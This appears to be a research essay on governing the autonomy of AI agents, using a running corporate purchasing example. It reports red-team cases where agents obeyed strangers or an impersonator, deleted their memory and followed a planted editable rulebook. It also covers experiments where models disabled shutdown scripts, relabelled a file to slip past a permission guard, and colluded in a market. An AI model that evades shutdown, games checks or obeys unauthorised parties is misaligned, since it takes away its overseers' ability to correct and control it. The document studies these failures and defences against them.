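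On a benchmark of 200 scenarios, this system scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found. A prompt-based filter scored 0.85. But 160 of the 200 scenarios are violations, so a program that raised an alarm every time would score about 0.89. The benchmark therefore gives little idea of how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary office, where nearly all messages are harmless.

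### Keeping secrets while keeping records

Firms have good reasons not to show each other their logs. Beta could learn from Alpha's log how much P may spend, which is valuable to a seller, and Alpha could learn from Beta's what discounts B can offer. The times of M's approvals would also show when M works. Joining two logs can disclose more than either contains alone, and Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general.

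True-or-false answers reduce the exposure but don't remove it. If B may ask whether P's limit exceeds any amount it chooses, ten well-chosen questions can locate a limit between 0 and 10,000 euros to within about 10 euros. Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, in *Security and Robustness Issues in Collaborative Runtime Verification*, treat such extraction as a security risk of decentralised monitors and propose formal methods for analysing it before a monitor is used. To reduce the risk, Alpha could answer questions only about an order that B has received, and limit how many questions B may ask.

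Another approach is to release records according to the reader's purpose. Johnson (2026) tested this in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, using a shared knowledge base rather than audit logs. The system compares each item's restrictions with the reader's declared purpose, security level and jurisdiction. Without these checks, it sent 158 notifications, 78 of which broke a restriction; with them, it sent only the other 80. The method relies on truthful declarations, and a supplier that wants to learn P's limit has a reason to declare itself an auditor, so Alpha would have to verify the reader's role independently.

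Alpha can also keep its log private while making later tampering detectable. At the end of each day, it could send an outside auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anybody alters an entry. In a dispute, Alpha shows the auditor the relevant entries, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint. This check does not reveal whether Alpha left something out before sending the code.

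The objection is strong against giving Beta a copy of Alpha's log, but much weaker against keeping a complete one. Changes to P's limit are rare, and each entry needs only a few facts: the act, the two times, the requester and the source of the requester's power. Alpha can store job titles in the log and employees' names in a separate file, and its own auditor should be able to read both. Beta needs to know only whether P has authority for the current order. If the firms later disagree about B's part in the increase, they can let a neutral auditor compare the two logs.

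## What changes when the agents are learned

An auditor can compare Alpha's log with Beta's without knowing how P works. The server's guard and the governors of an electronic institution also work the same way for scripted and learned agents. But these mechanisms cover only the acts that pass through them. Alpha still depends on P to decide whose requests to carry out, what counts as one order, and whether an instruction from M covers a new case.

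With a scripted P, Alpha could assume three things. A norm has one interpretation, because P's program compares a price with 1,000 in the same way every time. P recognises who holds authority, because a programmer specified which sender or file it takes its limit from. And P does nothing to influence how its autonomy is adjusted, because nobody programmed it to get its limit raised. The programmer may have made a mistake on any of these points, but P would repeat the same mistake each time, and somebody could find it in the code. A learned P may behave well one day and badly the next, after a slightly different message.

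### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six language-model agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in eleven main cases. Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Software called OpenClaw gave each agent a memory, chat channels and email, and let it run commands on its own virtual machine.

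Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so they resembled a P that could change its own limit, with no guard on the server.

### One norm, several readings

The agent Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted emails containing an invented owner's bank details and social security number. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number still in it. A norm against revealing secrets apparently covered only the first request.

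Agents can also interpret the same situation differently. Doug and Mira had the same owner and ran on the same model, but when a non-owner asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt at manipulation. Mira asked the owner for guidance and agreed to stop complying.

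M's instruction to P, "don't spend more than 1,000 euros per order without asking", also leaves open whether the limit includes delivery and whether P may buy a 3,000-euro machine in four orders of 750 euros. A scripted P applies the reading its programmer chose, but a learned P chooses a reading each time, and each reading amounts to a different permission. P can therefore widen its own autonomy by reading a norm loosely, while the recorded limit stays at 1,000 euros and the log contains no change. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in messages between agents, where natural language makes coordination flexible but brings back the misunderstandings that formal agent languages tried to prevent.

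### Strangers, an impostor and an editable constitution

The researchers had more success with authority than with any technical trick. In one case, the agents Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files simply because people with no connection to their owner asked. When another non-owner claimed to be in a hurry, the agent Ash provided a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. The agents mostly refused only requests that looked suspicious.

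Shapira and colleagues do not use the distinction between ability, permission and institutional power, but it helps show where the agents went wrong. The agents were able to do what the non-owners asked, and in many instances they also had weak permission, since no rule forbade it. But the non-owners had no power to assign them work. The agents behaved as if "nothing forbids this" implied "this person may tell me to do it". If Alpha lists the parties with power to assign work to P and B is not on the list, a request from B has the same status as P's own `raise` message. B may send it, but it creates no duty for P.

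In another case, a researcher took the owner's display name. Ash detected that the account was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then used the same name to contact Ash in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash treated the researcher as its owner. It obeyed an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and reassigned administrative access.

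This was a drastic, unauthorised change to an agent's autonomy. Ash applied a sensible rule of power, that its owner may shut it down, but was wrong about who its owner was. The impostor had no such power, so the order would have had no effect under a rule like Artikis and Pitt's. But Ash both judged whether the order was valid and carried it out, so its mistake alone allowed an invalid order to take effect. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, though they expect this to be harder once an agent works across several platforms. For P's limit, Alpha has the simpler option of having the server check M's credentials without involving P.

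In the most elaborate case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The document stayed on an outside website where the non-owner could still edit it, and they later added "holidays" on which agents had to follow special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to Jarvis without being asked.

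Ash could write to its own memory and probably broke no rule by saving a link. But only the owner had the power to decide who makes Ash's rules. By treating the document as binding, Ash in effect appointed the non-owner as a legislator, who could then add rules without persuading Ash of each one. Harrison and colleagues' access matrix would show a similar leak if it had an entry for the right to edit that document. The memory recorded where the rules were but not who could change them. If Alpha keeps P's purchasing policy in a shared file, Alpha should record both, and P should work from a copy that M has signed.

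Shapira and colleagues trace such failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom an agent serves, whom else it deals with, and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or forceful. Because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, they also regard planted instructions as a structural problem that no patch will remove. This is a good reason not to let P decide whether a message really came from M. The software that delivers the message can instead check the sender before P reads it.

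### What the agents refused

The researchers also report five cases in which their attacks did not work as planned. In one, an agent refused to pass on a fake system announcement that contained hidden instructions. It also ignored instructions inside an image and text disguised as configuration commands, and it resisted more than 14 variations of one approach. In another, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher presented it as a harmless exercise.

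Jarvis's refusal to alter stored emails is the most interesting of these for a theory of authority. Jarvis and the mail server shared storage, so a non-owner argued that Jarvis must be free to correct a bank account number directly. Jarvis replied that it would use only the proper interface. It distinguished what it was able to do from what it was permitted to do, even though nobody had built a barrier between the two.

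In another case, Doug and Mira correctly rejected a false claim of ownership, but on weak evidence. A researcher had emailed them, claiming to be their real owner and warning that a thief had taken over the owner's chat account. The agents checked the claim by asking through that account, where a real thief would have given the same answer. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

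These results do not give a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, so a refusal in this exercise is also weak evidence of safety. The agents had unusually free access to their machines, the software was immature, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Later models may do much better, but a model that detects more tricks would still need a reliable way to identify M.

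### Authority written into a model's training

Developers have tried to supply part of the missing stakeholder model by writing down whose instructions count and training their models to comply. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The edition that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 assigns every instruction a level of authority:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override in a conversation.
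2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products.
3. Instructions from developers, who build applications on the model.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override.

Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails.

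OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

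Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. It names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's principals. Operators are the businesses that build products on Claude, much like OpenAI's developers. The constitution generally gives Anthropic the most trust and users the least, but the ranking is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove.

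| Question | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose instructions count? | OpenAI's, then developers', then users' | Anthropic's, operators' and users', usually in that order |
| Who may extend trust? | A higher level may give authority to content that has none | An operator may trust users more than usual, up to the operator's own level |
| What authority does another agent's message have? | None, if it arrives as tool output or quoted text | It depends on the agent's role; instructions from an agent that is not a principal are only information |

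The two rankings resemble Bulygin's story of Rex and the Minister. But in Boella and van der Torre's logic, a derivation determines which norm prevails, whereas a learned model has to detect the conflict, classify the instructions and apply the ranking. Training makes it likely to do so but does not guarantee it.

Suppose O tells P, "M has approved 5,000 euros." Under the constitution, an agent that lacks the authority to approve something cannot gain that authority by passing on an approval. Claude should treat such a message as a report that M approved, and check it before doing anything with serious consequences. Aucher and colleagues require a similar unbroken chain of authority, but here P has to trace the chain by judgement.

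Under the Model Spec, the answer depends on how Alpha has connected its agents. The application labels each message as coming from a developer, a user or a tool, and the model cannot choose the label. This is a safeguard, similar to a governor that attaches the sender's role to every message. But OpenAI also describes the user label as a catch-all for data that somebody wants the model to have. O's messages have a user's authority if Alpha's software passes them to P as a user's, and no authority if it passes them as a tool's output. Whoever writes that software therefore decides what authority O has over P, perhaps without realising it.

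The labels are also too coarse to protect P's limit. If M and B both write to P through the same chat, both messages may be labelled as a user's. Alpha can add a developer instruction that only M may change the limit, but P must then work out which user is M, which Ash failed to do.

A developer can also change, for every customer at once, who may adjust an autonomy setting. In the 2026 edition of its rules, OpenAI moved the duty to control side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he cites Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. P's behaviour may change even when Alpha's own settings stay the same, so Alpha's auditor should record which model and which edition of the developer's rules P was using.

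In tests by OpenAI, overall compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are older models, and the tests also cover tone and personality, so the results don't show how often a model obeys the wrong person. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use do not yet fully reflect the 2026 edition. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on how models behave and on what developers do to make them comply.

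### Would an agent let itself be switched off?

An agent that reads its norms correctly and knows who M is may still try to influence M's decision. For example, it could hide a bad purchase or wait until M is busy to make a request. Researchers first studied the simplest form of this problem, in which a human wants to switch an agent off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that has a plan but does not know the plan's value to a human, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. A human who knows *U* allows the plan if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] to the robot, where E is the expected value. Acting is worth E[*U*] and switching itself off is worth 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than either *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as both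 alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose P wants to make a purchase that would gain Alpha 400 euros if it turned out well and lose Alpha 500 if it did not. M can stop the purchase, but it sometimes stops good purchases and allows bad ones.

| P's confidence in the purchase | P acts at once | M decides and never errs | M decides and errs one time in five |
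| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40 | 240 | 152 |
| 95% | 355 | 380 | 299 |

When P is 60% confident, it does better to let M decide as long as M errs less than about 45% of the time. When P is 95% confident, M's error rate has to be below about 6%. This is reasonable if P's confidence is justified, because M would then stop more good purchases than bad ones. If P is overconfident, it avoids M's judgement when Alpha needs it.

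The result holds only if P cares solely about what is good for Alpha, is uncertain about what that is, and regards M's decision as good evidence of it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible goals can remove the incentive to obey. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human sees everything the robot sees. They showed that even a robot that helps a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding the switch, because it has information the human lacks.

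The game also leaves out authority. The robot defers because the human knows more, not because the human is entitled to decide. If M makes poor decisions for a week, M still has the power to stop P, but P might lose its incentive to respect that power. A calculation of who would decide best therefore cannot replace a rule about who may decide, and the same limit applies to Scerri and colleagues' strategies for handing over decisions.

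### Learning from interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines how an agent that learns from rewards may also learn from being stopped. In the paper's example, a robot earns more by fetching boxes from outside than by sorting them indoors. When it rains, a human switches it off and carries it back in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although the human only wanted to keep it dry. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

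Whether it does can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward *r* to the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

```
Q-learning:  r + γ · (value of the best next action)
Sarsa:       r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)
```

Suppose P earns 10 points for completing an order with Beta and 7 for completing one with another supplier. M is reviewing Beta's contract and makes P abandon half its orders there, which earns 0 points. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning gives going to Beta a value of 10, because the best next action is still to complete the order. Sarsa gives it a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, less than the 7 from the other supplier, so P switches. In general, a P that learned with Sarsa would drift away from whatever M supervised most closely.

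Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. Both results describe what the agent learns in the long run, and they require it to keep exploring despite the interruptions. Safe interruptibility also does not ensure that the off-switch keeps working. It removes one reason for an agent to avoid interruption, but the agent could have others.

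In a system with several agents, one can learn from what happens when another is interrupted. Suppose O earns a reward when the agents it supervises complete orders, and M often stops P. O may learn to send work to agents other than P, even though M never interrupted O. El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues studied such cases in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They replaced the long-run condition with two others: the agents must still explore everything, and how often they are interrupted must not affect the expected change in what an agent learns at any step.

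They found conditions under which agents that observe one another's actions meet this definition. The same conditions are not enough for agents that observe only their own actions, because they can't tell whether a poor result came from their own choice or from another agent being interrupted. If the agents can detect interruptions, they can solve this by discarding observations made during an interruption. Alpha could make interruptions detectable by marking interrupted orders in any records it uses for training.

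These theorems do not carry over directly to agents built on language models, because their training mostly uses the results of actions actually taken, as Sarsa does, and developers usually finish it before the agent meets its owner. Experiments are more informative here. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and told them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, one of them in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system message, which should have higher authority, than when it was in the user's message.

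A strong drive to finish tasks could explain this just as well as a wish to survive. The cause matters less to Alpha than the remedy, since either motive could lead P to interfere with a reduction of its limit. Developers now explicitly forbid such interference. KIberblick reports that the 2026 Model Spec has a new section under which models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. The spec also includes a note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would cover an O that asks a helper to do what O may not. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude object openly to a decision but not resist it through deception or sabotage.

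Such training may well reduce the danger, but it is hard to state a norm against influencing M, because Alpha wants P to report when its limit gets in the way, and every honest report influences M. The norm would have to forbid only selective or misleading evidence, which P's governor cannot detect in a well-written message. M should therefore base its decision on figures from the order records, not on P's account of them.

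### Should norms stay explicit or be learned?

The first argument for explicit norms is that people can change them. Bădică and colleagues describe how older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation, which added a fact or rule permanently, and an "ask" operation, which drew conclusions from everything stored. People could read, edit and audit the contents of these systems. A language model has no proper equivalent of "tell". A fact in its instructions lasts only for the current session, and retraining is slow, expensive and liable to alter other behaviour.

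This matters most for revocation. If P's limit is an explicit rule, M can cut it on Wednesday and the rule changes that day. If P had learned the limit in training, M would have to retrain P and then test whether the old limit was gone. An auditor would also have no entry to inspect. Shapira and colleagues cite further evidence against relying on a model's reasoning about norms. Abrams and colleagues found that this reasoning varies with how the question is framed.

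Supporters of learned norms answer that explicit rules fail in cases their writers did not foresee. Bădică and colleagues accept that the older systems were brittle and that experts could never write down enough of what they knew. A literal limit of 1,000 euros per order lets P split a large purchase into smaller orders, whereas a P that had learned the limit's purpose would ask M first. Jarvis also protected the stored emails when no barrier was in place, which suggests that learned restraint can cover gaps a designer has left.

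OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly explains that the new edition is organised around values because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Anthropic goes further and generally prefers judgement to strict rules, with a few absolute prohibitions. Its constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to argue a model out of, but warns that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has widened.

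Neither company leaves authority entirely to the model's values. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own, so it asks them to follow the chain of command. Anthropic gives human oversight special priority for now, partly because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, and a model with bad judgement cannot be the only check on itself.

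The argument for explicit norms is stronger for autonomy settings. Few parties may change P's limit, the valid forms of change are easy to list, and the change must take effect at once, so Alpha has little to gain from letting P infer these rules. Learned norms are more useful within the limit, where P must decide whether a supplier seems honest or whether two orders are really one order. Researchers have begun to compare such arrangements in controlled experiments.

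The division is incomplete because explicit rules often depend on facts that a learned agent supplies. Suppose M lets P spend 5,000 euros on one particular machine from Beta. The server can check the amount and the supplier, but if it relies on P to describe the goods, P's interpretation still determines which machine the permission covers. Alpha can prevent this by having M approve Beta's product number and having the server compare it with the number on the invoice.

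## Experiments that place institutions around language-model agents

Alpha can state P's limit in P's instructions, have a server reject larger orders, or impose a sanction after a violation. In 2026 several researchers compared such arrangements by giving language-model agents the same task under different rules. Most of these experiments were about something other than autonomy, such as confidential files or fair competition, so applying them to P takes some care.

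### A planner and a restricted file

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes 5,280 simulated episodes from POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of AI agents. In the main experiment, with 2,304 episodes, a planning agent has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. It can send the file to a specialist inside or outside its organisation, but it is permitted to send the file outside only after approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised step that removes the sensitive content.

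Sending the file outside earns 10 points without approval and 9 with it. The internal specialist is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the episode. The planner has up to six actions, and if a guard blocks one of them it can try another. Four models took the planner's part under six conditions:

| Condition | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks finished without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
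| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt with the rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that reads the file's visible permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that reads the permission's provenance | 0 | 367 |

With no rule, planners never broke the policy when the internal specialist was worth 10 points, but they broke it in about 21% of episodes when the specialist was worth only 2.

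The 22 failures of the guard that reads the visible permission have a single cause. Each file has a root permission, which only approval or authorised removal of sensitive content can change, and a visible permission attached to its current version. The two normally agree, so a guard that reads either one gives the right answer. But in a quarter of the scenarios, Abdullah X let them come apart. An ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, could switch the visible permission to "allowed" while the root permission still forbade the transfer. All 22 violations happened in these scenarios, and in one typical episode the planner took three steps:

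1. It noticed that the visible permission ruled out the more valuable outside specialist.
2. It relabelled the file, which changed the visible permission to "allowed".
3. It sent the file outside, and the guard let it through.

In 8 of the 22 cases, the guard had already blocked the planner once, and in the other 14 the planner altered the permission before the guard had blocked anything. Nobody had told the planner to look for a loophole, although its instructions included the fact that the guard reads the visible permission. DeepSeek V3.2 used the loophole in 18 of its 24 chances and Mistral Small 4 in 4, while the small Gemini and GPT models never did. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in a quarter of its episodes under the same guard in a later test on the hardest cases.

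The provenance guard reads the root permission and the recorded acts that may legitimately change it, so a new label does not change its decision. It blocked at least one attempt in each of 51 episodes. The planner then finished the task properly in 44 of them and left it unfinished in 7.

Abdullah X does not use the term "autonomy", but the visible permission is an autonomy setting, and a planner that relabels the file has in effect raised its own limit. Payment software that relies on the number in P's configuration file has the same weakness.

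The detailed prompt and the provenance guard both ended with no violations, but under the prompt the planner never attempted one. As the theorem of Marino and colleagues would suggest, the prompt did not change what the planner was able to do, so avoiding violations depended entirely on what it chose to do. When Abdullah X reworded the task in a separate experiment, violations rose to 1.7% under the detailed prompt and stayed at zero under the provenance guard. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, which could mean several bad orders a month if P is busy.

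Abdullah X does not show whether prompts or guards work better, because the compared conditions differ in both information and enforcement. The detailed prompt explained that relabelling does not lift a restriction, but the instructions that came with the weaker guard did not. Abdullah X plans a further experiment to separate the two effects.

Only the planning agent made decisions. The simulation marked the task complete once that agent passed the file to a specialist, so no second model could misuse the file or drop the restriction. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark that covers what happens after such a handoff. It tests whether a user's limits still hold when well-meaning agents pass work to one another, since a goal can be passed on intact while its restrictions weaken.

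A smaller POLIS experiment did use several active agents. Four of them requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and software reduced any request above 30 to 30. Some agents needed less than 30 and had instructions to maximise everyone's welfare. They asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests when they didn't know the cap, and in 16 of 256 when they did. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought the number to zero. P might likewise treat a 5,000-euro limit as a target, so M should check the size of P's orders after raising the limit.

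### Fines and suspensions in a market

The next experiment, in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), uses sanctions instead of a guard. Two firms run by language models repeatedly choose how much to make of two products in a Cournot market, where prices fall as total output rises. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than the other. Such firms tend to divide the market, so that each specialises in one product, faces little competition and earns more.

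The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a "constitution" that prohibited collusion and market division. The third had a governance graph, which lists the possible standings of a firm and the permitted moves between them:

```
Active    → Warning → Fined → Suspended
Warning   → Active              when the warning expires
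Fined     → Credited → Active   after good conduct
Suspended → Active              when the suspension expires
```

A public file called the manifest contains this graph, the evidence required for each move, and the size and duration of the penalties. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and a suspended firm must produce nothing. A program called the Oracle checks the published quantities and market shares for signs of collusion. Another program, the Controller, then changes a firm's standing, but only by a move listed in the manifest. It records the evidence and the move in a log whose existing entries cannot be changed. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied.

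The design derives from electronic institutions such as AMELI, but its enforcement is softer because a firm that isn't suspended can choose any quantities and pay any resulting fine. The researchers intended the fines to meet the same deterrence condition as the sanction on O.

The researchers ran 90 simulations per condition and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| | No rule | Prompt only | Governance graph |
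| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean for two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The prompt had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, so reading the manifest was not enough to make the firms comply.

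The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks, because the Oracle and the grading scheme use much the same measures of specialisation and market share. A firm under review also received a notice advising it to diversify. Two firms that each cut the output of both products equally could keep prices high and still score well. Profits fell by about 16%, which suggests some real competition, but the fines themselves caused part of the drop. The prompt-only firms received no personal notices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

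Suspension is the part that concerns autonomy, because it withdraws a firm's freedom to produce for a fixed time, under a published rule and with the reason recorded. The Controller used it 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Alpha could write a similar graph for P that sets a limit of 1,000 euros in good standing, lowers it to 500 after a bad purchase, and specifies how P can regain the higher limit.

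*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, presents the governance graph as a general tool for defining who can act, what others can observe, what actions cost and how to record evidence. The market experiment mostly tests the costs. Neither firm could propose a change to the manifest or access the Controller's settings.

### A new model under the old rules

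Alpha will eventually replace the model that runs P, and M will want to know which safeguards survive the change. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) studied this in *Where Reliability Lives*, using a simulated mining settlement where five agents fetch water, dig ore and haul goods. A ledger accepts or refuses every act by checking it against the state of the simulated world, regardless of who the agent is or what it believes.

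The agents were originally scripted. Marsden and colleagues disabled parts of their programs, erased their working state in the middle of a task, and fed them false information. They also replaced them all with agents built on one language model, which had no memory beyond what the ledger told them. Five properties, chosen in advance, held in every run:

| Property | What put it under strain |
| --- | --- |
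| There is one accepted history | Agents held contradictory beliefs |
| Every refusal comes with a stated reason | Agents made 5,455 attempts because of a planted falsehood, and the ledger refused them all |
| Agents can recover their duties from the record | Agents restarted with no memory |
| The ledger never accepts the same work twice | Agents restarted halfway through a job |
| The ledger never accepts a false report of completion | Nothing, since all 2,581 reports by the language-model agents were true |

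Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that the large number in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because the ledger never had a false report to reject.

Many other results did depend on the agents. Agents that trusted the source of the falsehood wasted about 900 acts per run on it, while agents that distrusted the source wasted none. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the scripted agents retried about 40 times, whereas the language-model agents gave up after one to three attempts. A server outside P can therefore stop bad orders from a poor model, but M may still have to handle hundreds of useless requests.

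Another part of the study kept the agents the same and changed the institution's record-keeping. A tribunal had to decide who had sabotaged a mine. Under one rule, the record of a warning sign kept the earlier reading that it replaced, so a sudden overnight change prompted a closer look at the physical evidence. The rule reduced the number of sabotage cases in which the tribunal blamed an innocent party from 44 to 4 out of 107, while the number of unsolved cases stayed at 28. The equivalent for P's limit is to store the old value next to the new one, so that the jump from 1,000 to 5,000 euros is visible.

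The study supports the conclusion that a check outside the agent can keep working after a change of model, but nobody in the study widened or narrowed an agent's permissions. It used one simulated world and one language model, with three runs for each condition in the tests on agents. The agents also had no incentive to get around the ledger, whereas O may have one if Alpha rewards it for completed orders.

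### Deciding who loses out

Suppose Alpha's purchasing agents share a savings target, and Alpha suspends one agent whenever the group misses it. Alpha then needs a rule for choosing which agent to suspend, and the choice can affect whether the group meets the target.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested such rules in a game with three agents, who hold 12 units of resources between them and decide how much to contribute towards a common threshold. If they fall short, a rule determines who leaves the game. Chen kept the models, their goals and the task fixed and changed only the rule. The experiment covered 228 combinations of resources and thresholds, five rules and seven models, totalling 33,924 games.

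Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents removed by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. For six of the seven models, the safest rule was to remove nobody until the final round and then remove everybody if the threshold was still out of reach. Removing the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents on average, and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%.

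Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any combination. Chen illustrates the danger with three agents that hold 1, 5 and 6 units and together need 10. The two richer agents could reach the threshold alone, but they can also contribute nothing in the first round and let the rule remove the third. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was removed 81% of the time when the prompt said it would be the one to lose, and 22% of the time when Chen deleted that sentence but kept the rule. Over three rounds with the sentence still deleted, the rate rose to 65%, as the agents worked out the hidden rule from which agent was removed first.

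Chen treats removal as a stand-in for throttling an agent or shutting it down, so the game is a very simplified model of withdrawing autonomy. It gives a reason not to adopt a standing rule that always suspends the agent with the smallest budget. It also complicates the encouraging result from the mining settlement, where the ledger's refusals survived a change of model because they did not depend on the agents' choices. Alpha would have to retest a rule that works through incentives with each new model, because its effect depends on those choices.

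The method could be applied to other rules too, and Chen lists delegation and hierarchy among them, but the experiment did not cover either.

### Putting one agent in charge

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, study something closer to an ordinary change of mandate. They had a team of nine Claude agents, a manager and eight coders, write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it can't do both, so the agents had to choose between these goals. The researchers used the choice of an agent working alone as the standard, and ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

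Teams mostly put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave on another.

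The main explanation for the sepsis result is diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so fewer teams tested the whole program, and those that found a problem were less likely to fix it. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the single agent's estimated advantage from 24 percentage points to 4. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

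Several plausible remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others, and having agents review each other's code was no better. Naming one coder as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager increased the gain to about 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks.

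The safety lead had authority to change any file, whoever had written it. This widened its autonomy, although Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as responsibility. All the coders already had tools for editing files in a shared workspace, so the lead gained a permission and a duty but no new ability. The permission can't fully explain the lead's effect, since telling all eight coders to fix any safety problem they noticed did not reliably help. The effect seems to depend on one particular agent having the job.

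Alpha could use the same approach and make one agent responsible for checking purchases across the department. But an agent that may change any file may also change P's limit, so Alpha should exclude autonomy settings from that agent's mandate. The researchers tested only Claude models, and the software did not enforce the division of roles.

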